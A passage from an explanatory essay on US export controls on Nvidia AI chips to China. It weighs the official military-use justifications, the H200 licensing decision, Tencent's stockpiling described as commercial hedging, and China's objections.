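US officials have mostly justified the controls by what the chips can do rather than by how quickly China bought them. According to Fortune (2022), the August 2022 restrictions were meant to limit Chinese and Russian military capabilities. Alan Estevez, then the senior Commerce Department official for export controls, said in October 2022 that he wanted to keep technology with military uses from China's armed forces and intelligence services. *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026) attributes the continuing ban on Nvidia's best chips to similar concerns. This argument can justify a control even if every buyer is an ordinary company, because the armed forces might later use the same computers, but it doesn't show that the buyers had a military purpose.

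The US government has also not held a single view. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The H200 decision followed that reasoning. The administration probably would not have licensed the orders in return for a quarter of the revenue if it had believed they were preparation for war.

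Most reporting on the purchases treats them as commercial hedging. Toh's *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* describes Tencent building its inventory before restrictions took hold and then looking for domestic suppliers. BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023) adds that the company planned to use its existing chips more efficiently. These are sensible steps for a company losing a supplier.

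China's Foreign Ministry has repeatedly accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. China would make that complaint whether or not its stockpiling was innocent. The government has said much less about its own restrictions. Neither its industry ministry nor its planning agency answered Reuters' questions about the chips in Hong Kong.
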